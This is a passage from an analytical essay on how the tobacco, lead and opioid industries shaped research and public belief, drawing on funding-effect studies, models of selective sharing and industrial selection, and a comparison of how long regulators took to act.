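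An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 ordinary patients would become addicted. Screening keeps out half of them, and a third of the rest leave the study early, so about 27 remain. If staff notice and record one case in ten, they will report about three cases, which is close to the review's rate of 0.27 percent. Nobody knows what the real proportions were, but a low recorded rate is compatible with a much higher true rate.

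Researchers who looked for addiction have found higher rates, though their estimates vary widely. Greene and Chambers cite a 2007 review in which rates ranged from 0 to 50 percent across studies. They also describe a study in which Joseph Boscarino and colleagues assessed patients on long-term opioids and found that about 35 percent had met the criteria for an opioid use disorder, the current medical term, at some point in their lives. The result hardly changed under newer criteria that don't count tolerance and withdrawal in patients taking opioids under medical supervision, so those symptoms had not inflated it. But the figure includes mild cases and, because it covers patients' lifetimes, people whose disorder began before the prescription.

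Kevin Vowles and colleagues, in *Rates of opioid misuse, abuse, and addiction in chronic pain* (2015), reviewed 38 studies and put the average rate of addiction between 8 and 12 percent. Their average, too, counts people who were addicted at the time of the study, whatever the cause. In 2014, Mark Edlund and colleagues came closer to measuring new cases by following the insurance records of more than 500,000 people who had recently developed chronic pain. Over the next year and a half, doctors diagnosed abuse or dependence in about 0.004 percent of those who got no opioids, 0.7 percent of those on long-term low doses and 6.1 percent of those on long-term high doses. These figures are probably too low, since doctors miss many cases. Addiction may also be a cause of some of the higher doses, because people who are becoming addicted ask for more.

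A rate below 1 percent may therefore be about right for people who take small doses or take opioids for a few days. For people who take large doses for months, the evidence points to a rate of at least several percent, and perhaps 10 percent. Purdue applied the low figure to all patients while selling stronger and stronger tablets for daily use.

### Whether the drugs work for long-term pain

A patient might reasonably accept a risk of several percent in exchange for years of relief. But when Purdue began promoting OxyContin for arthritis and back pain, no randomised trial had compared opioids with other drugs for a full year. Roth's trial had a placebo group for two weeks. Patients reported improvement later, but by then everyone was taking OxyContin and those who did badly had left, so the trial couldn't show that the drug had caused the improvement.

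Erin Krebs and colleagues published the year-long SPACE trial in 2018 as *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*. They recruited 240 patients from veterans' clinics around Minneapolis who had moderate or severe pain in the back, or from arthritis of the hip or knee, despite taking painkillers. They randomly assigned half to opioids such as morphine and oxycodone, and half to other drugs, starting with paracetamol and anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen. In both groups, staff adjusted the drugs and doses to suit each patient.

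After 12 months the researchers asked patients how much pain interfered with daily life, on a scale from 0 to 10. The averages were nearly the same, 3.4 in the opioid group and 3.3 in the other. Pain was slightly worse in the opioid group, at 4.0 against 3.5, and those patients reported about twice as many side effects. Patients knew which drugs they were taking. If this affected the results, it probably favoured the opioids, because people tend to expect more from a strong painkiller.

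The trial did not find significantly more misuse in the opioid group, but it was too small to measure addiction well, and the staff supervised patients more closely than most clinics can. Most of the patients were men. Krebs and colleagues excluded people who were already taking opioids long term, so doctors can't use the result to decide whether to take such patients off the drugs.

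## What studies and models show about how funded research misleads

Most of the tobacco and opioid companies' internal papers became public through lawsuits. Scholars could then study how the companies had misled people and whether other industries had done the same.

Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian of science who has testified against the cigarette companies, wanted a name for the study of ignorance, and in the early 1990s the linguist Iain Boal suggested "agnotology", from the Greek for not knowing. Proctor argued that ignorance, like knowledge, has causes. Some questions stay open because nobody has got to them yet, and others because researchers chose to study something else, usually without meaning any harm. Proctor was most interested in ignorance that somebody creates or maintains on purpose, and cigarettes were his main example.

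Proctor also studied how tobacco companies defended themselves in court. When smokers sued, historians testified for the companies that everyone had long known cigarettes were dangerous, so the smokers must have accepted the risk. The companies also argued that nobody had proved cigarettes caused disease. Together, these arguments imply that the public had known for decades something that scientists had yet to establish.

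### Lists of tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg looked for common methods in five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists disputed global warming. They listed 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language, and tried to influence agencies or laws. Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five tactics are the most effective and, together, the strongest sign of manufactured doubt.

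Goldberg and Vandenberg's evidence doesn't quite support either claim. They chose the five groups because other writers had already documented the groups' deceptions, and they didn't compare them with honest organisations. A cancer charity also recruits famous doctors, criticises weak studies, lobbies legislators and sometimes exaggerates. Of the five shared tactics, only misrepresenting data is dishonest in itself. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that honest people use some of the 28 tactics, and they give more weight to suppressing information than to tactics such as hosting a conference.

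Legg and colleagues sorted the tactics of eight industries into five broad strategies and 19 narrower ones. Seven of the 19 turned up in every industry:

- paying for "safe" research
- suppressing unfavourable results
- attacking or misrepresenting other people's science
- hiring outsiders to repeat the industry's message
- producing summaries and teaching materials
- holding educational events
- seeking press coverage

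The first two affect what evidence exists or becomes public, while the other five affect what people hear about it. Some examples are blunt, as when a Philip Morris scientist's experiments on rats suggested that nicotine was addictive, and the company told him to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never publish. Others would be hard for an outsider to judge. After a study linked the metal beryllium to lung cancer, scientists paid by the industry reanalysed the data with different settings, and the increase in cancer was no longer statistically significant. Honest statisticians also reanalyse data, sometimes with good reason.

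Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry but only 10 in gambling. Tobacco companies may have used more of them, but courts also forced those companies to release far more documents. The researchers warn that a gap in their table doesn't mean an industry avoided that strategy.

Two members of the same team later used the list to examine a new case. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, collected over 700 items about the foundation, which Philip Morris International had funded since 2017. The original funding agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company, and a 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence". On a publishing site where authors choose their reviewers, the foundation had one of its grantees review a paper, and he praised it without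 disclosing the connection.

They also found all seven kinds of "safe" research on their list. One kind is research that suggests causes of harm other than the product. Their example is a sentence that attributes smoking to learned behaviour, genes, social surroundings and nicotine dependence. They count it because it leaves out what tobacco companies did. That omission may be significant, but the sentence is true, and many independent psychologists could have written it. A list like this can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't establish that someone is acting in bad faith.

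### Measuring the funding effect

Another approach is to compare the conclusions of funded and independent researchers on the same question. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this for review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Reviews suit this comparison because every reviewer can draw on the same published studies. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 and had assessors grade their quality without knowing who wrote them.

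| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94 percent) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13 percent) |

Only the authors' ties to industry predicted a review's conclusion; its quality, its date and whether it was peer reviewed did not. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so most readers could not have taken the funding into account.

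According to *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item from the time, reviewers with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find secondhand smoke harmless. That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding it harmless were 29 to 2 for reviewers with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which Barnes and Bero adjusted to 88 to account for other factors. As percentages, 94 percent of the first group found it harmless, about seven times the 13 percent in the second. That is still a very large difference, but it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. The industry looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence, so in many cases the opinion may have come before the payment.

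The effect in medicine is smaller. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues, including Bero, updated a review for the Cochrane Collaboration. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

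On the usual checks of method, the sponsored studies were generally no worse than the others, and they were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting which treatment. But those checks don't cover every source of bias. A company can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best rival, or against a low dose of that rival. It can also leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. A more innocent explanation is that companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The Cochrane figures can't separate these causes.

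The choice of comparison may matter just as much for food. In 2025 Miguel López-Moreno and colleagues reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and the risk of heart disease. Of the 15 independent trials, 11 had results unfavourable to meat, compared with none of the 29 trials with links to the meat industry. Beef may look harmless next to chicken or white bread and harmful next to beans, so two careful trials can produce different results because they compared beef with different foods.

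Sponsors may also influence which questions researchers ask. Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 articles that tobacco companies had funded between 2008 and January 2022. Chemistry was the largest field, and public health made up less than 2 percent. This doesn't prove bias, since a cigarette maker has ordinary reasons to employ chemists. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues provided a better comparison in a 2026 study of social media research. They found that about half the work in top journals had industry ties, mostly undisclosed, and that researchers with ties paid less attention to the effects of the platforms' own features.

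### A propagandist who only shares real studies

A company can mislead people without paying for any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of a propagandist who only chooses which of other people's studies to pass on, a strategy they call selective sharing. The scientists in the model are choosing between two treatments, but the same mathematics applies when they are studying a possible harm.

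Suppose that each person in a study either has a harmful outcome or doesn't. If the product had no effect, the probability of a harmful outcome would be 0.5. In fact it is 0.6. The model runs in rounds:

1. Scientists who think the product is probably harmful each run a study with the same number of subjects.
2. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone who hears a result updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.
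3. Officials, who do no research and start out doubting the harm, hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs in the same way.
4. The propagandist looks through all the studies from that round and sends the officials only those in which fewer than half the subjects had a harmful outcome.

The rounds continue until either every scientist is more than 99 percent sure of the harm or none thinks it likely enough to keep testing.

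The propagandist depends on studies that get the wrong result by chance. About 37 percent of honest studies with 10 subjects will show harmful outcomes in half the subjects or fewer, compared with only about 3 percent of studies with 100 subjects. The table shows the results of dividing 1,000 subjects into studies of each size.

| Studies | Expected number with half or fewer harmful outcomes | Expected number with fewer than half |
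|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 subjects | 37 | 17 |
| 10 studies of 100 subjects | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An even split doesn't favour either side, so the propagandist in the model shares only the studies in the last column. A real lobbyist could also quote the even splits as evidence of no effect. Either way, the small studies provide plenty of material and the large ones most likely none, even though the total amount of evidence is the same.

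A few misleading studies can outweigh all the accurate ones if officials hear from only a few scientists. Officials in the model assume that the probability of a harmful outcome is either 0.6 or 0.4. Each harmful outcome they hear about multiplies their odds in favour of the higher probability by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each harmless one divides the odds by 1.5. The total change in their odds therefore depends only on the margin, which is the number of harmful outcomes minus the number of harmless ones.

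In one example, 20 scientists each study 10 people per round. An average study finds six harmful outcomes and four harmless ones, a margin of +2, so an official who listens to four scientists hears a total margin of about +8 per round. But about 3.3 of the 20 studies find fewer than half harmful outcomes, with an average margin of about −2.8. The propagandist sends the official all of these, for a total of about −9.4, which outweighs the +8. The official becomes steadily more confident that the product is harmless, while the scientists are becoming sure that it is harmful.

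If the official listens to five scientists, their total rises to +10, and the official slowly comes to believe the truth. Doubling the number of scientists to 40 doesn't help an official who still listens to only four, because the propagandist now has twice as many misleading studies to choose from. Larger studies help a great deal. When each study has 100 subjects, a single scientist contributes about +20 per round and the propagandist only about −1.6.

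Weatherall and colleagues found the same patterns when they ran the full model a thousand times for each combination of settings. Officials did better when they consulted more scientists, when the effect was larger and when the studies were bigger. A longer scientific debate could hurt officials when the propagandist was winning, because it gave the propagandist more time to mislead them. In earlier models, by contrast, scientists often did better if they took longer to agree, because they were less likely to settle on a wrong answer.

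In a second version, the propagandist pays for studies and publishes only the favourable ones. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. With money for 1,000 subjects, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one person each and publish the 400 or so in which nothing bad happened. A single study of 1,000 people would almost certainly show the harm and leave nothing to publish. A study of one person would impress few readers, so real sponsors can't go nearly this far. Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, since it costs little and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work.

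Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to give controversial issues balanced coverage. In a third version of the model, a journalist reports one study from each side in every round. Officials take much longer to reach the truth, but they still reach it because studies that show the harm tend to be stronger evidence than studies that don't. In the example above, one study from each side gives an average margin of about +1.1 per round, compared with +4 for two studies picked at random.

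The officials in this model somewhat naively treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample, and they may count a study twice if they also hear about it from a scientist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead people. The model doesn't allow for officials who discount the studies because they know someone has filtered them. It also leaves out lobbying, political donations, lawsuits and smokers' wish to believe that cigarettes were safe. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove that selective sharing delayed action on tobacco, but they think the model and the historical record together make a strong case.

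The model doesn't fit the early dispute over smoking very well. The effect was so large, and the cohort studies so big, that a propagandist who could only share real studies of smokers would have had very few favorable ones to share. Secondhand smoke fits the model much better, because it raises the risk of lung cancer far less than smoking does, and small studies often miss an effect of that size.

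### A sponsor who funds honest scientists

All the scientists in that model use equally good methods. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, ask what happens when methods differ and a company can choose whom to fund. They begin with the 1970s and 1980s, when many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

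Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the money. The funding helped him publish a great deal, and he later wrote textbooks and advised the Food and Drug Administration. His measure gradually became the standard one, even among researchers without company funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens, perhaps hundreds, of thousands of people.

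In their model, 20 scientists compare giving a drug with giving no treatment. Patients do well 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent of the time with it, so the drug is harmful. But each scientist measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Scientists run between 50 and 100 trials per round, share their results and update their beliefs honestly. Now and then one of them leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, with scientists who run more trials more likely to be copied.

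A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. If it funds 100 more trials for a scientist who was running 75, that scientist, now running 175, is 2.3 times as likely to pass on a method as an unfunded colleague still running 75. Results that favour the drug become more common immediately, and the methods that produce them spread over time. Holman and Bruner found that the more the company spent, the less likely the scientists were to settle on the right answer, even though none of them changed a belief or a method because of the money.

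Public funding can make this worse. Suppose a government agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A scientist who runs 60 doesn't qualify, but one who runs another 20 with company funding does. The agency then gives public money to a scientist the company chose. In the model, the scientists did better if the agency ignored company-funded work when deciding whom to support, though real agencies would find that hard to do.

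A sponsor can also choose scientists by topic. Weatherall and colleagues mention that the cigarette companies' research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work linked asbestos to lung cancer. Hueper was right, and the companies could use his findings to draw attention away from cigarettes. CTR's grants for work on heredity and viruses helped the companies in much the same way. The model doesn't describe lead research, because the Kettering Laboratory did nearly all of it, leaving no wider group of scientists to choose from.

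Holman and Bruner made the scientists in their model incorruptible to show that a field can become biased without anyone being corrupt, so their model can't be used to estimate how often money corrupts people. It also leaves out the usual way of correcting a bad method, because its scientists never question their measure of success. Cardiologists eventually did question theirs, and several who had taken company money helped run the trial that exposed the drugs' harm.

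### Identifying dissent in bad faith

In their 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue against responding to the damage funded dissent can do by discrediting dissenters or keeping them out of the debate. They agree that some dissent is harmful, but they don't think anyone has a reliable way to identify it. Motives are hard to observe, and company funding doesn't reliably separate sincere, correct scientists from careless or dishonest ones. Rules of good practice don't settle which dissent is harmful either, because scientists often disagree about the rules themselves.

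De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that if scientists treat doubt as a sign of corruption, some honest critics will keep quiet about real problems for fear of helping an industry or being mistaken for its friend. They think the campaign against dissenters misses a larger problem, which is that many people distrust scientific institutions, sometimes with good reason, or disagree with a policy because of their values.

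The history of lead supports part of their argument. In 1965 Clair Patterson was the dissenter, and any system for silencing people who rejected the consensus would probably have silenced him.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner had proposed a test in 2015 that doesn't depend on motives. In their view, dissent from a scientific claim holds back knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
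- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It treats the risk of regulating a safe product as more serious than the risk of leaving a harmful one on sale.
- Those two risks fall mainly on different people, such as shareholders and the public.

Patterson passes this test because, even if his methods had broken the standards of the day, he was not asking the public to bear a risk for a producer's benefit. Research that ignored any relative risk of 2 or less for secondhand smoke fails it, since epidemiologists had no such standard and the people breathing the smoke would have suffered from the mistake. Fisher is a harder case. He demanded more proof than most epidemiologists did, but it is difficult to say which standard he broke. De Melo-Martín and Intemann can fairly object that the second condition brings back the problem of deciding whose standards count.

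The test still seems better than guessing at motives, because people can use published work to argue about each condition. But it applies to only one piece of research at a time. In the model of selective sharing, every study is honest and meets every standard, so no test of individual studies would catch the propagandist. An official would have to ask how many other studies there were and what they found.

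## How much of the delay the industries caused

A company can try to mislead people and still have little effect. Judging how much these campaigns delayed government action requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. The dates below, all for the United States, can still show when the delays occurred. "Strong evidence" means evidence of harm to the public or to ordinary users, so it excludes evidence of harm to workers in lead factories. A "restriction" means any new national rule that bound the sellers.

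| | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Opioids for lasting pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1912 | 1977 |
| First strong evidence | 1979 | 1950 | 2014 |
| First official finding of harm | 1973 | 1964 | 2001 |
| First binding restriction | 1976 | 1966 | 2001 |
| Years from warning to strong evidence | 57 | 38 | 37 |
| Years from strong evidence to restriction | −3 | 16 | −13 |
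| Years from warning to restriction | 54 | 54 | 24 |

A minus sign means the restriction came before the strong evidence. On these dates, only cigarettes fit the familiar story of a government failing to act on good evidence. The government acted on incomplete evidence with lead and opioids, so the question for those two is mostly why better evidence took so long.

### Why the dates can be disputed

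The 1922 warning about lead is fairly well documented. Besides the letter to the Public Health Service, several scientists wrote directly to General Motors before the factory deaths. Kovarik quotes one of them, Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

The date of strong evidence is much less certain. The table uses Needleman's 1979 study of children's teeth because Patterson's 1965 paper didn't show that lead made anyone ill. Using 1965 instead would change the gap between evidence and restriction from −3 years to 11. The restriction could be dated to 1973, when the EPA announced its limits, or 1976, when a court upheld them. The bans of 1924 were local and didn't last. The *New York Times* called Chicago's 1984 ban on leaded gasoline the first of its kind, although Kovarik found that the paper had covered the earlier bans.

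For cigarettes, *Polonium and Lung Cancer* credits a 1912 monograph by Adler with first suggesting that smoking causes lung cancer. Adler was guessing about a disease so rare that doctors had recorded only 140 cases worldwide by 1889. Researchers in Germany and the American biometrician Raymond Pearl had data shortly before the Second World War, and counting from their work would cut the gap between warning and restriction to under 30 years. The official finding could also be dated earlier. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes Surgeon General Leroy Burney testifying in 1957 that "excessive" smoking was "one of the causative factors in lung cancer". The 1966 restriction was only a mild warning on the packet, and cigarette commercials stayed on American television until 1971.

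The opioid dates are the hardest to defend. Medina and Diamond's 1977 warning was about headache patients, but people had known for much longer that opioids were addictive. *Kratom Use Within the Context of the Evolving Opioid Crisis* recounts that widespread abuse in the 19th century led to federal laws restricting access. OxyContin was therefore under strict controls from the day it went on sale, and Purdue's campaign did more to weaken doctors' existing caution than to delay a new rule.

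The table lists the Food and Drug Administration's 2001 label change as the first new restriction because it forced Purdue to drop a claim and add a strong warning. But Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, write that the change also expanded the drug's market for long-term use. Under a stricter definition, the first restriction might date from October 2014, when the government moved hydrocodone combination pills into the tightly controlled class that already held oxycodone. The table dates strong evidence to 2014 as well, based on Edlund's insurance study of addiction, but evidence that people were abusing OxyContin and dying came more than ten years earlier.

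### Cigarettes: belief and smoking after 1953

The cigarette companies began their joint campaign in January 1954, so it can't explain any earlier delay. Pollsters happened to ask Americans about lung cancer that same month and kept asking. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the results.

| Poll | Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer |
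|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39 percent |
| June–July 1957 | 50 percent |
| July 1958 | 44 percent |
| June 1959 | 55 percent |
| June 1962 | 47 percent |
| July 1963 | 53 percent |
| March 1964 | 62 percent |
| April 1972 | 71 percent |
| August 1977 | 81 percent |

By June 1954, 90 percent of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. The tobacco companies couldn't keep the research from the public, but they could affect how many people believed it. Between 1957 and 1963, the share who believed it hardly changed, though the evidence grew much stronger. Each poll reached about 1,500 people, so chance alone could shift a result by two or three points either way, and it probably explains some of the changes between polls.

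A successful campaign would produce a plateau like this, but so would a public waiting for an official verdict. The jump of nine points within about two months of the Surgeon General's 1964 report supports the second explanation. Both explanations could be true, since the companies were also trying to delay an official verdict.

Canada provides a rough check. Belief there rose from 38 percent in 1954 to 54 percent in 1963, almost exactly as in the United States. If the Frank Statement, which ran in American newspapers, had greatly held back belief, it should have risen more in Canada. But Duch and his colleagues point out that the two countries had very similar media, so Canadians probably heard much of what the American companies were saying.

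The companies broke the promises they made in the Frank Statement. In 1955 Clarence Cook Little, their research committee's scientific director, told the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow that if anyone found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, "it would be made public immediately". The next year R. J. Reynolds kept Rodgman's discovery of carcinogens in Camel smoke secret. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the industry's research council, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. The chairman of Philip Morris said in 1998 that he didn't know whether anyone died from smoking. The company acknowledged the medical consensus on its website in October 1999, but four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

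The promises' effect on smokers is harder to show. A 1959 poll for Philip Morris found "surprising little concern about the health aspects of cigarettes". In a study Reynolds sponsored in 1970, 68 percent of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or didn't know. These polls are good evidence that the companies knew their customers were misinformed. But they can't show how much of the misinformation came from the Frank Statement, because there was no comparable group of smokers whom the companies hadn't tried to reassure.

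Cigarette sales are even weaker evidence of how much delay the industry caused. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that consumption fell 6 percent in 1954 and then rose again. The recovery followed the Frank Statement, but companies were also heavily advertising filter cigarettes, which many smokers thought were safer. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent from 1944 to 1972. From 1954 to 1972, belief in the link between smoking and lung cancer rose from 39 to 71 percent. Many people may have quit while others started, but wider belief in the link clearly did not by itself greatly reduce the share who smoked.

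Nicotine dependence explains much of this. *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a government review, reports that 70 percent of smokers already agreed in 1964 that smoking was harmful. It distinguishes the belief that smoking is dangerous from the belief that "my cigarette smoking is dangerous to my health". In 1970, 25 percent of smokers thought their own kind of cigarette was probably less hazardous than others, and only 6 percent thought it more hazardous. Companies encouraged this belief by advertising filters and low tar. The advertising was also misleading, but it reassured smokers about a brand without needing to dispute the research.

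Governments also had money at stake. *Early life exposure to cigarette smoking and adult and old-age male mortality* reports that the federal tax on a packet of 20 was 6 cents in 1921, when a premium brand cost about 15 cents. Taking 40 percent of the price gave the government a reason to act slowly, but no document here shows an official delaying for the sake of revenue. CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*, from a tobacco history centre at the University of Alabama, blames government, universities and health organisations for preferring endless research to action. It also traces that preference to the companies' committee of 1954, so the industry would still share the blame.

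### Britain's timetable

British cigarette companies made their case more quietly than the American ones, and their scientists had little respect for the American committee. If the American campaign caused most of the delay, we would expect Britain to have acted much sooner than the United States.

Britain acted a little sooner than the United States in some respects. The Royal College of Physicians reported on smoking in 1962, two years before the Surgeon General's committee. Britain took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965, six years before the United States, but didn't put warnings on packets until 1971, five years after the United States did. *Bringing you the best*, a history of tobacco sponsorship, dates the peak of British cigarette sales to 1973, about when American smoking began its steady decline.

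British officials had reasons to hesitate that did not come from the tobacco industry. *Medicine and the Public* describes how Ernest Kennaway examined death records in the 1930s and pointed to cigarettes, in work published in 1947. The work had little influence because many people didn't yet accept statistical correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that governments would have acted promptly if the American companies had kept quiet. The campaign may still have had an effect, since British smokers and officials could read American news, Fisher was British, and the British companies had good reason to welcome doubts that someone else had paid to spread.

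### Opioids: states with triplicate prescription forms

Alpert and colleagues found a better comparison for OxyContin, because five states had a rule that discouraged Purdue from selling there. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe tightly controlled drugs on a state form in three copies. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and especially disliked being monitored.

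Purdue's focus groups in 1995 found that doctors in these "triplicate" states would hardly ever prescribe OxyContin. The researchers who ran the groups advised Purdue to market the drug only to doctors in other states. By 2000, distributors were shipping over two and a half times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states.

Before 1996, overdose deaths followed similar trends in both groups of states, though the triplicate states had the higher rate. Alpert and colleagues measured how much deaths then rose in each group and subtracted the triplicate states' rise from the other states' rise. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country equally, such as the national campaign to take pain more seriously. The difference is their estimate of the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin.

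| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31 percent |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68 percent |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76 percent |

"Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts" calculates that states that didn't require triplicate prescription forms when OxyContin was launched would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had required them.

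Triplicate states might have differed from the rest in some other way, a real worry with only five of them, so Alpert and colleagues ran several checks. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms didn't cover, sold at nearly the same rate in both groups. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease didn't follow the pattern of overdoses, as they might have if economic despair were the cause. The estimate grew when the researchers compared the four big triplicate states with the four largest others, and they rarely found an effect as large when they treated randomly chosen states as if they had used the forms.

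The triplicate forms themselves might have protected people, whatever Purdue did. In 2001 about 42 percent of California's doctors hadn't ordered any, so they couldn't prescribe the drugs that required them. Indiana and Michigan used triplicate forms until 1994, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the triplicate states. But after OxyContin arrived, overdose deaths in Indiana and Michigan rose just as they did in states that had never used the forms, so the habits the forms had taught doctors didn't protect people there.

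That is good evidence that marketing sustained the difference between the two groups after the last triplicate programme ended in 2004. Purdue sent its sales force to the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that started with few prescriptions kept getting fewer visits. Before 2004, both the forms and the lighter marketing were in effect, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Alpert and colleagues also didn't have Purdue's early spending by state, so they relied on its plans and on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44 to 71 percent higher per person outside the triplicate states.

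The estimate covers everything Purdue did to sell the drug, including its sales calls, its courses and its pitch that two tablets a day were more convenient. It also covers the claim that under 1 percent of patients become addicted, but nobody has measured how much that claim contributed. Many of the later deaths also involved heroin and fentanyl, which some users turned to after Purdue made its tablets harder to crush in 2010.

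Most overdose deaths would have happened even at the triplicate states' level of exposure, so other causes mattered a great deal. *Is Europe facing an opioid crisis like the United States?* lists the campaign to treat pain as a vital sign, looser state and federal laws, and "pill mills" (clinics that sold prescriptions to nearly anyone). Regulators also erred with the 1995 label, whose sentence on abuse became central to Purdue's marketing.

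### Lead: why the evidence took so long

Nobody has a comparison this good for leaded gasoline, because the countries that limited it before the United States did so only slightly earlier. West Germany capped the lead in gasoline from 1972, and Japan made its regular grade unleaded in 1975. Most of western Europe went on selling some leaded gasoline until about 2000, several years after the American ban. Lack of an alternative doesn't explain why other countries adopted the fuel, since two dozen industrial nations besides the United States were routinely using alcohol in motor fuel, according to a 1925 American government report that Kovarik cites.

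Countries beyond the reach of Ethyl's lobbying in Washington did not act decades sooner than the United States, which suggests that the lobbying was not the main cause of delay. The comparison is a poor test of Kehoe's influence, though, because foreign officials read the same studies from his laboratory.

The lack of federal power over TEL in 1925 was an obstacle, but cities and states could ban it, and three already had. Congress could also have given that power to the Surgeon General, as it gave it to the EPA in 1970, and a finding of harm would have been the best reason to do so.

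TEL was also valuable to drivers, and a government that knew about some of the harm might still have accepted it for a while. Officials also had conflicts of interest. The Public Health Service belonged to the Treasury, whose secretary, Andrew Mellon, was a major owner of Gulf Oil. Kovarik found that Gulf had a contract at the time to treat more than 11 million gallons of gasoline with TEL, but he gives no evidence that Mellon interfered.

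The better case against the industry is about research that nobody did. The 1926 committee asked for public money to keep studying the fuel and didn't get it. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported that 20 children who had survived lead poisoning had behaviour problems. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and his work did not continue. These children had been visibly poisoned, so the study was weak evidence about the effects of exhaust. But it raised the question Needleman answered 36 years later, and doctors already had blood tests and intelligence tests they could have used to study it.

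### How much to blame on manufactured doubt

The first restriction on cigarettes came 16 years after strong evidence of harm. The companies had no campaign for the first four of those years, and scientists spent much of the next three gathering the cohort studies that made the case convincing. That leaves nine years, seven between the 1957 study group's verdict and the Surgeon General's and two more before the warning labels. The campaign very probably lengthened this period, since the companies were working hard to keep the question open and public belief did not change. Britain's example suggests that they delayed the official finding by a few years at most. It is much less certain how many people the campaign kept smoking for longer, because smoking fell so little even after most people accepted the link.

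Manufactured doubt probably delayed action on secondhand smoke more than action on smoking itself. The health effect of secondhand smoke was small enough to dispute, and non-smokers weren't dependent on the product, so two of the main rival explanations for inaction are weaker in this case.

Industry control of research probably delayed the evidence on lead by at least a decade, and may have delayed it by two or three. This estimate deserves only moderate confidence because it depends on a judgement about which studies other people would have done. The delay could also have happened without manufactured doubt, because one industry-friendly laboratory had nearly all the data, and that could slow the evidence even if Kehoe believed everything he published.

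The evidence that a company's selling caused deaths is stronger for opioids than for tobacco or lead, but there is less evidence that manufactured doubt caused a delay. Purdue's marketing very likely accounts for a large share of the overdose deaths since 1996, perhaps a third in the states it targeted. False reassurance about addiction must have helped the marketing, because doctors had told Purdue that abuse was their biggest worry. But the regulator changed the label within six years of the launch, and deaths kept rising long afterwards.

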